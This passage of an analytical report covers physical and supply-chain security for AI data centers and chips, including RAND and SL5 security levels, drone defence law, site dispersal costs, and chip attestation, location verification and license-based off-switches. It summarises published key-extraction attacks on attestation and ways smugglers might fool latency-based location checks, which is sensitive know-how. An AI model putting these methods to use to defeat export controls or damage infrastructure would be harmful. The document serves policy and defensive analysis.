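| Power grid | High; Texas officials counted 246 storm deaths in 2021 | Very high (J) | Simonovich and Beato: data centers aim for 12 hours of backup | One network serves a whole region (J) | Wood Mackenzie: 128 weeks' wait for a large transformer | Very large; Google Cloud lost services for 15 hours after a 3-millisecond dip |
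| Water supply | High (J) | High, mostly local (J) | Tankers and bottles, too few for a city (J) | Usually one system per city (J) | Days to months (J) | Hospitals, firefighting, some cooling (J) |
| Telecoms and subsea cables | Moderate, if emergency calls fail (J) | High (J) | Other cables, radio, satellites (J) | Low in rich countries, high on islands (J) | Hours on land, weeks at sea (J) | UA.News: US departures stopped for almost five hours |
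| Oil | Low at first (J) | Very high (J) | International Energy Agency: 90 days of stocks | A few exporters and straits (J) | Weeks to years (J) | Transport, farming, backup generators (J) |
| Chip factories | None (J) | Very high, but delayed (J) | Few; existing chips keep working (J) | AI Frontiers: one dominant chipmaker, one critical supplier | Years (J) | Shortages of new electronics and AI hardware (J) |
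| Cloud and inference sites | Low, mainly through delayed care (J) | Financial Express: $300–500 million insured, for one day without Microsoft 365 | Google Cloud: other zones, with some delays and errors | Khaleej Times' *UK power outage hits Google Cloud services, disrupts Revolut banking* (2026): three providers at this scale in the UK | Google Cloud: 6 hours in London; months after a strike (J) | IBTimes UK: banks, courts, small firms |
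| Training clusters | None (J) | Tens of billions of dollars for the largest sites (J) | Other clusters, if the owner can get time on them (J) | High for the largest training runs (J) | Months to years (J) | Delays the next model (J) |

AI hardware compares worst with other critical infrastructure on concentration and the time needed to rebuild a destroyed site, and best on immediate harm to life. The judgments about AI are the most likely to become outdated. People will always need water, but the "low" rating for cloud and inference sites holds only while doctors, dispatchers and engineers can still work without them.

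### Guarding chips like enriched uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments treat advanced AI chips the way they treat enriched uranium, mainly to keep the chips from terrorists and small pariah states. This comparison is based on what someone could do with the hardware, rather than on what happens when it stops working.

Under the plan from Hendrycks and colleagues, a seller would need a license that identified the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Companies with good records could earn exemptions if they reported every resale or move. Officials would visit data centers and use tamper-evident cameras to check that the chips were there, and would look for undeclared sites in satellite pictures. When an owner declared a chip broken or obsolete, someone would verify that it was out of use, to prevent secret resale. The plan would also add features to the chips, such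 as location checks.

They justify the comparison with the link between compute and AI performance. In the analyses they cite, compute and performance on standard tests have a correlation above 95 percent, which they liken to the way the amount of fissile material affects a bomb's yield. They also think rivals could cooperate, as the United States and Russia did after the Soviet collapse, when an American program helped secure poorly guarded nuclear material. China doesn't want terrorists to get advanced chips any more than the United States does.

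The analogy between AI chips and uranium is partly sound, because both are physical, hard to produce and possible to count. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) notes that few actors have enough compute to build advanced AI models, just as few states could enrich uranium on an industrial scale. It says the United States and China together have more than two-thirds of the world's compute. In some ways chips should be easier to control than uranium, because each has a serial number and one company makes most of the advanced ones.

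AI chips are hard to track partly because there are so many of them. If officials lost track of 1 percent of the 14.3 million American accelerators in the CSIS projection, 143,000 would be missing, which is about the Center for a New American Security's median estimate for all the chips smuggled to China in 2024. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium. Inspectors can weigh uranium, measure its enrichment and detect its radiation at a port, but a chip gives off nothing that would distinguish it from other electronics in a container.

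Uranium's civilian and military uses are also much easier to tell apart than those of AI accelerators. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to less than 5 percent, while weapons typically need about 90 percent, so measuring enrichment gives good evidence of what the owner could be planning. The same accelerator can translate contracts or help design a weapon. The Bulletin describes the lack of a clear line between civilian and military programs as an important reason why nuclear controls transfer badly to AI.

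Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, makes a cruder version of the argument. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says comparing GPUs to atomic bombs is stupid* quotes him saying that a billion people have Nvidia GPUs and that he recommends them to his family. The CSIS projection gives the United States and China a combined total of about 19 million accelerators, so nearly all of those people must own gaming cards or other small chips, whereas the proposal concerns high-end AI chips. Huang has a financial interest in selling GPUs, but he is right that most buyers have harmless purposes, and any controls would burden them too.

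AI Frontiers raises a better objection, which is that AI's value rises gradually, whereas a state either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't. Even an old, crude bomb changes how other countries treat its owner. No particular number of chips has that effect, so a regulator would have to pick a threshold and defend it.

The article also argues that chips are too hard to withhold, citing large-scale smuggling and China's ability to build its own industry eventually. Export controls do leak, but nuclear controls have too, and North Korea built nuclear weapons despite them. Imperfect controls can still be worthwhile if they make the buyer wait or pay more. The AI Frontiers article accepts that export controls gain time and objects mainly to the hope of locking AI down completely.

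Models are harder to contain than chips. A stolen bomb design is of little use without uranium, but a small group with a few servers could use a stolen or freely published model. Guarding the chips does not secure copies already in circulation.

Chips also lose most of their commercial value within years, while uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years. Smuggled chips are still worth guarding against because, even as they fall behind newer ones, they become more useful for any fixed task as methods improve. If the compute needed for a task halves every year, a job that takes 32 chips today will take one in five years. A retired accelerator that is worthless to OpenAI could still be valuable to a terrorist group, which makes verified disposal one of the more sensible parts of the proposal.

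Registers, licenses and spot checks would probably work for chips roughly as they do for other controlled goods. Guarding each chip like weapons material would not be worth the cost, because a few suitcases can hold enough uranium for a bomb but only enough accelerators to fill, at most, a small server room. Strong physical protection is much easier to justify at a large cluster, where one attack could damage billions of dollars' worth of hardware.

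## What does it take to protect a data center and its supply chain?

Protecting a data center takes separate defenses against theft, tampering, hacking and physical attack, because a measure that stops one often doesn't stop another. Owners can easily afford most of the basic measures, such as guards, separate control networks and spare parts. But a private company alone can't hold off a determined state. The best-known security scale for AI covers the theft of models, not damage to hardware.

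### RAND's five levels

Most discussions of AI security use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND. RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model and asked experts which attackers could carry out each one. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker that a system at each level should be able to stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

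| Level | Attacker it should stop | Physical protection that RAND adds | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Whatever a commercial cloud site already has | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Guards; restricted and logged visits | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, insiders | Guards or locks at all times; searches for intruders and hidden devices | 2 |
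| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state agencies | More guards; a log of every entry; no devices near the equipment | 4 |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | Supervision of everyone inside; routine device inspections | 8 |

RAND considered only the theft and copying of models, so its list of attacks includes armed break-ins and military takeovers only as ways to reach a model. Some of its security measures also protect hardware. A search for hidden recording devices might also uncover a saboteur's device, and SL5's strict limits on hardware suppliers would make hardware trojans less likely. But RAND explicitly excluded protecting a model's integrity and availability, so its security levels don't cover drone attacks, burned power transformers or spare parts.

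At SL5, protection against theft can slow recovery from sabotage. RAND would put security far ahead of availability, for example by forbidding engineers to connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault. An operator that followed this rule might stay offline longer after an attack.

The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5. A later RAND report extends the scale to the know-how behind AI models but still doesn't cover sabotage of hardware.

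### Later work on the highest level

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of what SL5 would require. It was written by members of the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI companies, data center operators and government. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft is meant to defend against an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

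Unlike RAND, Thiergart and colleagues include integrity and availability among their goals, but their building rules come from the standard that US intelligence agencies use for rooms where they handle secrets. The most sensitive areas need continuous walls, floors and ceilings, no windows, radio shielding, and double-door entrances that admit only authorized people. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the owner stores the protected material. These rules are meant to keep information from getting out, and a wall that blocks radio waves will not necessarily stop a blast. Under the draft, the choice of rules depends on whether the owner is worried about sabotage as well as theft.

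Official American guidance is at an earlier stage. The agenda for a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, lists talks on the SL5 draft and on RAND's work toward an SL3 standard (NIST, 2026). *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft issued in July, covers only the computing environment. It leaves the perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a related project. These areas include most of what a saboteur would attack.

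### Where do companies stand?

In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. She thought that a few might have started on SL4 and that some were much further behind. In 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* guesses that OpenAI is slightly above SL2 and reports that Google DeepMind claims to have implemented SL2.

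These are outsiders' estimates and a company's description of itself, not audits. They also rate the companies that develop models, which often rent their data centers, so OpenAI's rating is little evidence of how good the guards are at Abilene, where Oracle supplies the computing. Nobody seems to have published a comparable rating of how well the big sites would withstand sabotage.

### The Gladstone report

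Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, argued that omitting sabotage was a serious mistake. They work at Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government on AI risks. Over a year they interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers, employees of AI companies and data center builders. In November 2024 they also toured a data center with former soldiers and intelligence staff, who looked at it as a hostile state would.

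One of the former soldiers estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. Harris and Harris concluded that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion site for more than six months.

The published version omits the method and the component, and the lengths of the gaps are randomized so that readers can't guess the missing words. This was sensible, but it makes the estimate impossible to check. A reader can't tell whether there was a spare component, how much of the site would have stopped, or whether the attackers would first have had to get past the guards. The price also seems to cover only equipment, while a real attacker would need people, time to study the site and a way to escape.

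The headline figure therefore rests on a few spoken estimates, mostly about one site. The long outage is the more credible of its two parts, given Amazon's experience in the Gulf and the wait for large transformers. But Yandex's quicker recovery suggests that a building can be lost for a year without its service being down that long.

One of the former soldiers said that simple, cheap additions would block the lowest-cost versions of the attack. The report's warning about retrofits concerns spying instead. According to Harris and Harris, existing buildings probably can't meet the SL5 requirements against spying, such as shielding against electromagnetic eavesdropping, because these depend on the building's layout. An expert they interviewed thought that SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years and that SL5 would almost certainly need new buildings.

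Some of their other claims are weaker. They write that Chinese-made transformers are known to have contained back-door electronics, citing a Christian Broadcasting Network story. In the best-known case, the US government took a Chinese transformer to Sandia National Laboratories for examination but has never published its findings. They also consider it almost certain that China has penetrated every leading American lab, but much of their evidence comes from unnamed people.

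Their most useful advice is probably to have people with experience of such attacks review a data center's design before construction. They suggest starting with a test setup as small as eight GPUs, which a team can build, attack and improve quickly. They aim to make attacks hard enough that the victim can tell who was responsible and threaten to retaliate, and they don't expect anyone to build an impregnable site.

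### Site, fence and staff

An owner can reduce the risk by choosing the site carefully. Most drones launched from abroad can't reach the interior of a large country, and an attack far from a city endangers fewer people. But distance protects a site less than it used to. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones hidden in trucks to attack Russian air bases thousands of kilometers from the front. An owner also can't hide a site that appears in satellite pictures and public permits. Developers usually choose a site where they can get power soon over a safer one that would have to wait two years for a grid connection.

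Fences, cameras, vehicle barriers and guards protect a data center against thieves, arsonists and lone intruders, and they are cheap by the industry's standards. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for leave. If each person costs $120,000 a year, 20 posts cost $12 million a year, at a site like Abilene with about $31 billion worth of hardware and buildings. But a fence only delays an intruder until someone responds, and private guards would not stop soldiers. Some of the equipment a site needs is also outside the fence. The substation that a man allegedly tried to blow up in Mesa serves data centers, but their guards would not normally patrol it.

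Staff vetting reduces the risk from people who already have authorized access. The SL5 draft has five tiers of checks, which get stricter the closer a person gets to the most valuable models and equipment. The top tiers require interviews with the employee and with people who know them. Only top-tier staff may enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and they must always go in pairs, so a saboteur would need an accomplice or an inattentive colleague.

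Thiergart thinks that American government clearances are too slow for AI companies, and that strict rules about who may know what would reduce productivity too much. Harris and Harris consider the many Chinese nationals at American labs a major risk. Thiergart replies in effect that the industry can't replace its foreign staff, and that the United States should welcome anyone who passes a new kind of check. She is probably right that nationality is too crude a test. It would exclude many honest people, and a citizen can also take a bribe or give in to blackmail.

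Vetting works worst for people who are on site briefly, such as construction crews, delivery drivers and repair technicians. An unauthorized group reportedly reached an unreleased Anthropic model in April 2026 through access the company had given a contractor, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough without help from the government, which has intelligence files an employer can't see.

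### Power, cooling and control networks

Walls and screens around transformers, generators and chillers protect them from gunfire, vehicles and small explosions. The best-known American attack on such equipment took place at the Metcalf substation near San Jose in April 2013. Gunmen did about $15 million in damage to 17 transformers, and repairs took 27 days. The utility, PG&E, rerouted power and avoided a large blackout. It later announced $100 million in security improvements at its most important substations, but in August 2014 thieves cut through the fence at Metcalf and stole construction tools.

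A data center could copy most of PG&E's improvements for a very small part of its budget. Fully enclosing equipment such as chillers is harder, because some of their surface has to stay open to the air to release heat. A chiller in a sealed concrete box would soon stop working.

Separate control networks are the main defense against hackers such as Volt Typhoon, who get into an office network and try to reach the equipment behind it. An owner can keep the cooling and power controls off the internet and connect them to the office through a one-way link, which lets temperature readings out but no commands in. This costs little if engineers plan it from the start, though it is somewhat less convenient because suppliers have to send someone to fix their machines instead of doing it remotely.

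That visitor is also the weak point. Stuxnet reached Iranian machines that had no internet connection, probably on USB drives. In the Singapore outage of 2023, an authorized contractor sent the wrong signal. Operators also need manual valves and switches, and staff who have practiced using them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that control equipment becomes a more important target when the attacker is a state.

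### Suppliers, shipments and spare parts

To keep tampered parts out, a buyer can buy only from suppliers it has inspected. The SL5 draft calls for owners to list their parts by importance, buy only from approved makers, extend the same rules to those makers' own suppliers, and test and inspect what arrives. These measures should catch counterfeits and crude alterations but would probably miss a well-designed hardware trojan.

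Buyers also often have little choice. Harris and Harris report that one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 percent of the world's management-controller chips, including those in every Nvidia DGX server. They want a simple American alternative that outsiders can easily check. A former intelligence official told them that only full control of every part, from the mine to the installed machine, would guarantee safety. No country could achieve that within the lifetime of current chips. Thiergart thinks there isn't time even to bring the supply chain home, so owners will have to assume that some parts are bad and limit the damage they can do. Checks built into the chips may help.

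Seals and trackers are used against theft and tampering on the road. A numbered seal costs a few dollars and shows the receiver that someone has opened a crate. But researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested more than 200 kinds of seal and found that one practiced person could defeat them all with simple tools, usually within minutes, so seals are more useful against opportunists than against an intelligence service. They also don't stop a false driver from taking the whole truck. To prevent that, the shipper has to check the driver's identity by calling a phone number it already had, which is cheap but may hold up a truck for an hour.

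Spare parts shorten an outage whether a bomb, a hacker or a worn bearing caused it. Their main limit is that large transformers are often custom-made, so a spare built for one site may not fit another. An owner also has to store the spare away from the site, or the same attack could destroy it. American utilities already share some of the cost by pooling spare transformers, and data center owners could do the same if they agreed on a few standard designs.

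*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo) suggests that the government consider a reserve of critical AI components, modeled on its oil reserve. A reserve makes more sense for transformers and pumps, which stay useful for decades, than for accelerators. The government could also move a damaged site to the front of the queue for replacement equipment. The Defense Production Act already lets officials prioritize certain orders for transformers and gas turbines, according to IFP (2025), a Washington think tank. This doesn't increase the supply of transformers, so another buyer has to wait longer.

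### Why can't owners shoot down drones?

A private data center operator in the United States can legally watch for drones but generally can't stop them. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so anyone who shoots one down risks up to 20 years in prison under the statute that protects airliners. Jamming a drone's radio signal violates communications law, and taking over its controls may violate laws against computer intrusion and wiretapping. Detection can also be illegal if the equipment intercepts the drone's communications. Cameras and radar carry less legal risk, though radar may need a license.

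Congress has good reasons for these limits. A falling drone or a stray bullet can kill someone, and a jammer can disrupt aircraft navigation and emergency calls. A guard also can't easily tell an attacker's drone from one flown by a hobbyist or a news photographer.

Since 2018 the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice have had the power to disable threatening drones, and the military and the Energy Department have similar powers at some of their own sites. A defense law of December 2025 extended the power to state and local police who have federal training and use approved equipment. Private guards still don't have it, so they have to call the police, who may arrive too late because a small drone flying at 60 kilometers per hour covers the last two kilometers in two minutes.

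For now, owners mostly have to rely on fixed defenses such as nets, screens and stronger roofs. These can stop a small drone or set off its explosive early, but they do little against the larger drones that Iran, Russia and Ukraine have used. Even giving owners the right to shoot drones down would not be enough against the larger ones. Iranian drones hit Amazon's buildings in the Gulf states even though those states have modern military air defenses.

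The most effective response in the Gulf was Amazon's decision to move computing work to its data centers in other countries. A company with only one cluster could save its data but would have nowhere else to run its workloads. Building underground, as the UAE is reportedly considering, would be harder.

Ukraine has moved schools and hospital wards underground and built concrete shelters around important transformers. The shelters can withstand drones and debris but not a direct hit from a large missile. A school is much easier to bury than a data center because it needs little more than fresh air and light. A one-gigawatt data center turns almost all of its electricity into heat, so even if the servers are underground, the cooling equipment and power lines have to reach the surface, where drones can hit them. Norway's Lefdal Mine data center avoids part of this problem by cooling its halls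 with cold water from a fjord, but few other sites are near one. Burial would also bring the long construction delays that Hendrycks and his co-authors expect.

### One large site or several?

Copies at a distant site protect data and models, but they don't replace hardware. A developer that stores a half-finished model elsewhere can continue training if it finds another cluster. To protect the ability to compute, the owner has to spread its accelerators across sites too. Storing copies is cheap compared with training, but the Foundation for American Innovation notes that each one is a portable version of the model that a thief could steal, and that existing standards don't cover this risk well enough.

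Suppose an owner has $38 billion, which Epoch AI estimates is the cost of one gigawatt of capacity, and can build either one large site or five smaller ones. With ordinary guarding, each site has a 5 percent chance per year of an attack that shuts it down for a year. Spending $1 billion on hardening would cut the large site's risk to 2 percent. These two risks and the cost of hardening are invented to compare the options. If the investment loses value evenly over five years, losing the full gigawatt for a year costs $7.6 billion.

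Five small sites take more guarding than one large site. If all the sites are square and the total area is the same, the five small ones have 2.2 times as much fence. Suppose the large site needs 12 guard posts, each small site needs 6, and each post takes five guards to staff. The owner then has to employ 150 guards for the five sites, compared with 60 for the large one. At $120,000 a year per guard, the difference is about $11 million a year.

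The network costs more than the guards. Four links of 500 kilometers each would cost $200 million at an assumed $100,000 per kilometer. But the largest cost is the time accelerators spend waiting for data. In the usual training method, the sites must combine their changes to the model after every step. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, these changes take up 2 terabytes. A link that carries 10 terabits per second needs 1.6 seconds to send them and another 1.6 to return the combined result. If each step takes 30 seconds of calculation, the accelerators spend almost 10 percent of their time waiting, which wastes about $730 million worth of hardware a year.

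| Yearly cost, in millions of dollars | One site, ordinary guarding | One hardened site | Five sites, ordinary guarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss from attacks | 380 | 152 | 380 |
| Hardening, spread over five years | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Guards | 7 | 7 | 18 |
| Links, spread over five years | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Waiting during training | 0 | 0 | 730 |
| Total | 387 | 359 | 1,168 |
| Chance of losing everything in a year | 1 in 20 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 3.2 million |

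Spreading out leaves the average loss unchanged here, because the owner loses a fifth as much in each attack but has five times as many targets. The chance that at least one site fails rises to 23 percent, but dispersal protects against losing everything at once. The 1 in 3.2 million chance of losing all five sites doesn't apply to a coordinated campaign, such as Ukraine's against Yandex. An attacker who can manage only one attack, however, does a fifth as much damage to a dispersed owner.

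The result depends heavily on the waiting time. If the sites combine their changes only every ten steps, the waiting costs about $80 million a year, though the model may learn a little less from each step. Training across sites is already practical. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model in several data centers, and Microsoft has built a dedicated network linking its Fairwater sites in Georgia and Wisconsin. Inference needs hardly any traffic between sites, so without the links and the waiting, five sites would cost about $400 million a year, close to the cost of one.

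An owner that cares only about average losses should probably train at one hardened site and spread its inference across several. A government that fears war might also want to spread out training and be willing to pay for it. The American Security Project wants more data centers partly for this kind of redundancy.

Protecting against spies makes it harder to spread computing across sites, so an owner that fears both theft and bombs may have to decide which is the greater danger. Under the SL5 draft, each group of machines that can directly read a protected model has to be in one building. The draft also limits how much data can leave over a cable, so larger transfers between such groups have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this may make training across distant sites infeasible. They suggest that some kinds of training might work with one exchange a day,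 but call this speculative.

### Who should pay?

Owners will spend too little on security if other people bear much of the loss. In the example, hardening saves the owner an average of $228 million a year, so it is worth doing at $200 million a year but not at $300 million. If an outage also costs the public as much as it costs the owner, hardening saves $456 million a year in all, so it is still worth doing at $300 million. At that price, someone else would have to contribute at least $72 million a year to persuade the owner.

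Nevo gives two reasons to expect such a gap: a company's peacetime profits don't suffer if a foreign state plants a back door for use in a war, and a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris he guessed that OpenAI's leaders knew about the danger but were more afraid of losing the race.

Ordinary property insurance doesn't cover damage from war. Data center owners can pass the risk on to their customers, as Yandex did after the drone attacks, but customers can do little to prevent the loss.

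It seems fair for owners to pay for fences, vetting, separate control networks and spare parts, because these protect their own property and also prevent ordinary accidents. Requiring these measures of every company would keep careful companies from being at a disadvantage. Air defense and counterintelligence are different because only governments can lawfully provide most of them, and they already do so for other industries.

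The hardest case is a site that could resist an attack that a state treats as a top priority. Nevo thinks such a site would cost tens of billions of dollars and is unlikely to be built without government support. He proposes that the government own these sites and run them with private partners, as it does its national laboratories. The government would first build small pilot sites that run finished models. Taxpayers might reasonably object to buying data centers for some of the richest companies in the world, though the objection is weaker if the government owns the sites and can use them for its own work.

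Governments can also offer companies incentives to improve security. *Compute in America* (Datta, 2025) proposes special zones where companies that meet security standards get faster energy permits. IFP would attach security requirements to federal loans, and Thiergart suggests cheaper power. Such offers cost the treasury less than building a site, but faster permits give neighbors less time to object and do nothing for existing data centers. The government would also have to check that companies keep their promises. Nevo wants government agencies to test strategically important AI systems every three months with realistic attacks, including physical break-ins, and to require quick fixes for any weaknesses they find.

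## Can chips prove where they are, and can they be switched off remotely?

A modern accelerator can prove which chip it is, and a server can time that proof to confirm that the chip is within a certain distance. Neither check is reliable if someone has copied the chip's secret key. The most robust remote off-switch still exists only as a design. By early December 2026 the US Congress was close to requiring anti-smuggling checks on exported AI chips, but under the latest public text ordinary inventories would suffice and no kill switch is required.

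### How a chip proves its identity

The proof is called attestation. During manufacture, the maker gives each chip a secret key, a long number that the chip can use but never reveals. The maker also issues a certificate with a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures but not to forge them. When the chip starts, it calculates a short fingerprint of its firmware. Changing even one bit of the firmware would change the fingerprint.

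A verifier, such as the maker or a government office, then sends the chip a random number. The chip signs this number and the measurement with its secret key and sends them back. The verifier checks the signature against the certificate and the measurement against a list of approved firmware. It also checks that the reply contains the number it just sent, so an attacker can't reuse an old reply.

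Attestation would have exposed the dummy servers in the Super Micro case, because a sticker with a copied serial number can't produce a cryptographic signature. But attestation doesn't show where a chip is or who is using it. It would also miss a hardware trojan, because it measures firmware, not circuits.

### What physical attacks have broken

Anyone who copies the secret key can sign replies on another computer and pass them off as the chip's. In late 2025, university researchers published three attacks on attestation in ordinary server processors. In each, they put a small circuit board between a memory module and its socket to watch or redirect the data passing through.

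*Battering RAM*, by a team led from KU Leuven in Belgium, used a board that cost about $50 to read protected data on Intel servers and defeat AMD's attestation, in both cases on machines with the older DDR4 memory. *WireTap* and *TEE.fail*, by teams at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used equipment costing less than $1,000. Their attacks worked because these processors always encrypt the same value at the same memory location to the same result, so an eavesdropper can recognize patterns and work out a key. *WireTap* took an attestation key from an Intel server with DDR4, and *TEE.fail* extended the attack to DDR5, which current servers use.

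These attacks defeat confidential computing, in which a cloud customer relies on attestation to ensure that the machine's owner can't read the customer's data. TEE.fail also used stolen processor keys to fake the protected environment around an Nvidia GPU. However, none of the three attacks copied the GPU's own key. A data-center GPU's memory is sealed in the same package as the chip, so there is no socket where an attacker could insert a board. A location check that relied on the server's main processor would therefore be more vulnerable than one signed by the GPU.

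Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed these protections to stop physical attacks. That limit is reasonable for a customer who picks a reputable cloud company, but a smuggler owns the server and can take as long as necessary to attack it. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) emphasize in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that chip security has mostly protected users from outsiders, whereas here the user may be the attacker.

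Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler who wants to hide 10,000 chips needs 10,000 keys. Stealing them one at a time is slow, which gives the defender some advantage. A software flaw that let owners read the key on any chip would be much worse than a laboratory method that takes a day per chip.

### Timing the reply

Location verification extends attestation by measuring how long a chip's signed reply takes to reach a server. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its request, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds traveling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometers of the server.

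Suppose a customer claims that a chip is in Johor, Malaysia, and the checking server is across the strait in Singapore. A 10-millisecond reply is strong evidence that the chip isn't in China. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take nearly 20 milliseconds. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 26. Leaving a computer in Johor to forward the question to Shenzhen wouldn't help a smuggler, because the signal would still have to make the whole trip.

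Congestion, indirect cables and the time a chip takes to sign can only make the chip seem farther away. If signing takes 5 milliseconds and the verifier doesn't allow for it, the radius grows by 500 kilometers. An owner can also add delay deliberately, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that a regulator can assume a chip is in a forbidden country unless its measurements place the chip outside one.

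They also warn that an owner might make a chip seem nearer by using a faster connection. This is possible if the verifier relies on typical internet speeds instead of the physical limit. For example, if a 10-millisecond round trip in some region usually corresponds to 500 kilometers because of detours, a smuggled chip on a direct private line could be twice as far away as the verifier thinks. The limit of 200 kilometers per millisecond also applies only to glass. Radio and laser links through air or space approach 300, so a cautious verifier would extend the 1,000-kilometer radius to 1,500. In the Johor example, that would still rule out Hainan.

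A verifier with only one server can learn very little about a chip's location if that server is badly placed. If the only server were in Tokyo, a chip that really was in Johor would take at least 53 milliseconds to reply, so the verifier could at best place it within 5,300 kilometers of Tokyo, a circle that includes almost all of China. With several servers, the verifier can draw a circle around each one and narrow the chip's location to the area where they overlap. More servers also make it harder to defeat the check by flooding one server with traffic or tampering with its clock.

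The method works worst near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from China, so even a server in Hanoi would need a reply within 2 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is in China. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using satellite links in such places, although these might require antennas and a trusted clock near the chip.

A missing reply is harder to interpret than a slow one. A chip that doesn't answer may be in Shenzhen, but it may also be switched off, under repair or in a data center that its owner keeps off the internet for security. If 1 percent of a million exported chips failed to answer on a given day for innocent reasons, someone would have to look into 10,000 cases. The draft SL5 standard requires sites to be isolated, and the more isolated a site is, the less it can take part in such checks.

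### What is available now

The basic method works on existing chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100, using the chip's built-in ability to sign its identity. But a demonstration doesn't show that the method can check millions of chips, and O'Gara and colleagues list accuracy, false alarms and scale among the open questions.

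In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a system mainly for helping customers manage their data centers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, customers install the software themselves, and it uses operating data and network delays to estimate where GPUs are. Nvidia doesn't automatically receive the location of every customer's chips.

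On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use the system. Qazinform's *Nvidia tightens global oversight of AI chips amid security concerns* explains that customers can use it to show American export officials which Nvidia products they have and where. It covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, roughly as many as Epoch AI's latest update added to its count for the Abilene site alone. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or punish customers who ignore it.

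Fleet Intelligence should help an honest cloud company prove that it still has its chips. It is much less certain to catch a dishonest one, which could delay installing the software, leave it off some machines or report a breakdown. Nvidia could enforce the requirement by refusing to sell more chips to customers whose machines stop reporting. That threat would matter to customers who want the next generation of chips, but not to a shell company that plans to disappear after one large order.

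### Licenses that expire

Location checks don't stop a smuggled chip from working. To prevent this, a maker could build chips that need a digital license to run. Each license would cover a certain amount of work, measured for example by the ticks of the chip's internal clock. After that, the chip would slow down or stop until its owner obtained another license.

O'Gara and colleagues describe three precautions against cheating. The licensing authority signs each license, so an owner can't forge one. Each license has a higher number than the last, and the chip rejects old numbers, so an owner can't reuse one. Each license also identifies the chip it is for, so an owner can't use it on other chips. Intel already uses licenses commercially in its On Demand service, which unlocks extra processor features after the customer pays.

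An expiring license works better against smuggled chips than an "off" command, which a smuggler can block by unplugging the network cable. A chip with an expiring license stops working unless it receives a new one.

The quickest way to introduce licenses would be through firmware, using security features that chips already have. Petrie, who had proposed this earlier, acknowledges in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) that a skilled attacker with the chip in hand might need to defeat only one part of the scheme.

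### An off-switch in thousands of pieces

Petrie's newer design would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each would prevent a minor but necessary operation, such as an addition or the routing of data, from running without a license. A few disabled blocks would spoil the chip's calculations, so an attacker would have to bypass most of them without damaging the circuits around them.

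Each block has an allowance of operations, which starts at zero when the chip is switched on and is used up as the block runs. To add to it, the block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the licensing authority. The authority signs a license for that number, and the block checks the signature before increasing its allowance. The blocks store only a public key, so an attacker who photographs one learns nothing that would help to forge a license. The random number is 128 bits long, so even after 36 trillion licenses, the chance that a new number would match an old one is about 1 in 10 trillion trillion.

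The blocks would take up little space. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

The main threat Petrie considers is a secret private project with $1 billion and good engineers, trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. A state working openly is a more ambitious case. Such attackers could try to edit circuits with a beam of charged particles, but each chip would need thousands of precise edits. If an edit took one minute and a chip needed 5,000, a single machine would take about 83 hours per chip and 95 years for 10,000 chips. The one-minute figure is invented, but the design does have the advantage that attackers must repeat the work on every chip.

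The design is weaker against flaws that all the blocks share. An attacker who finds a flaw in the circuit that checks signatures can get past all 10,000 identical copies of it. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs, including one that uses no cryptography. In that design, the authority and the block share 10,000 secret bits, and each license has to contain 50 of them that the block picks at random. Petrie estimates that after five years of monthly renewals, which would have revealed up to half the bits, guessing one license would take about a year.

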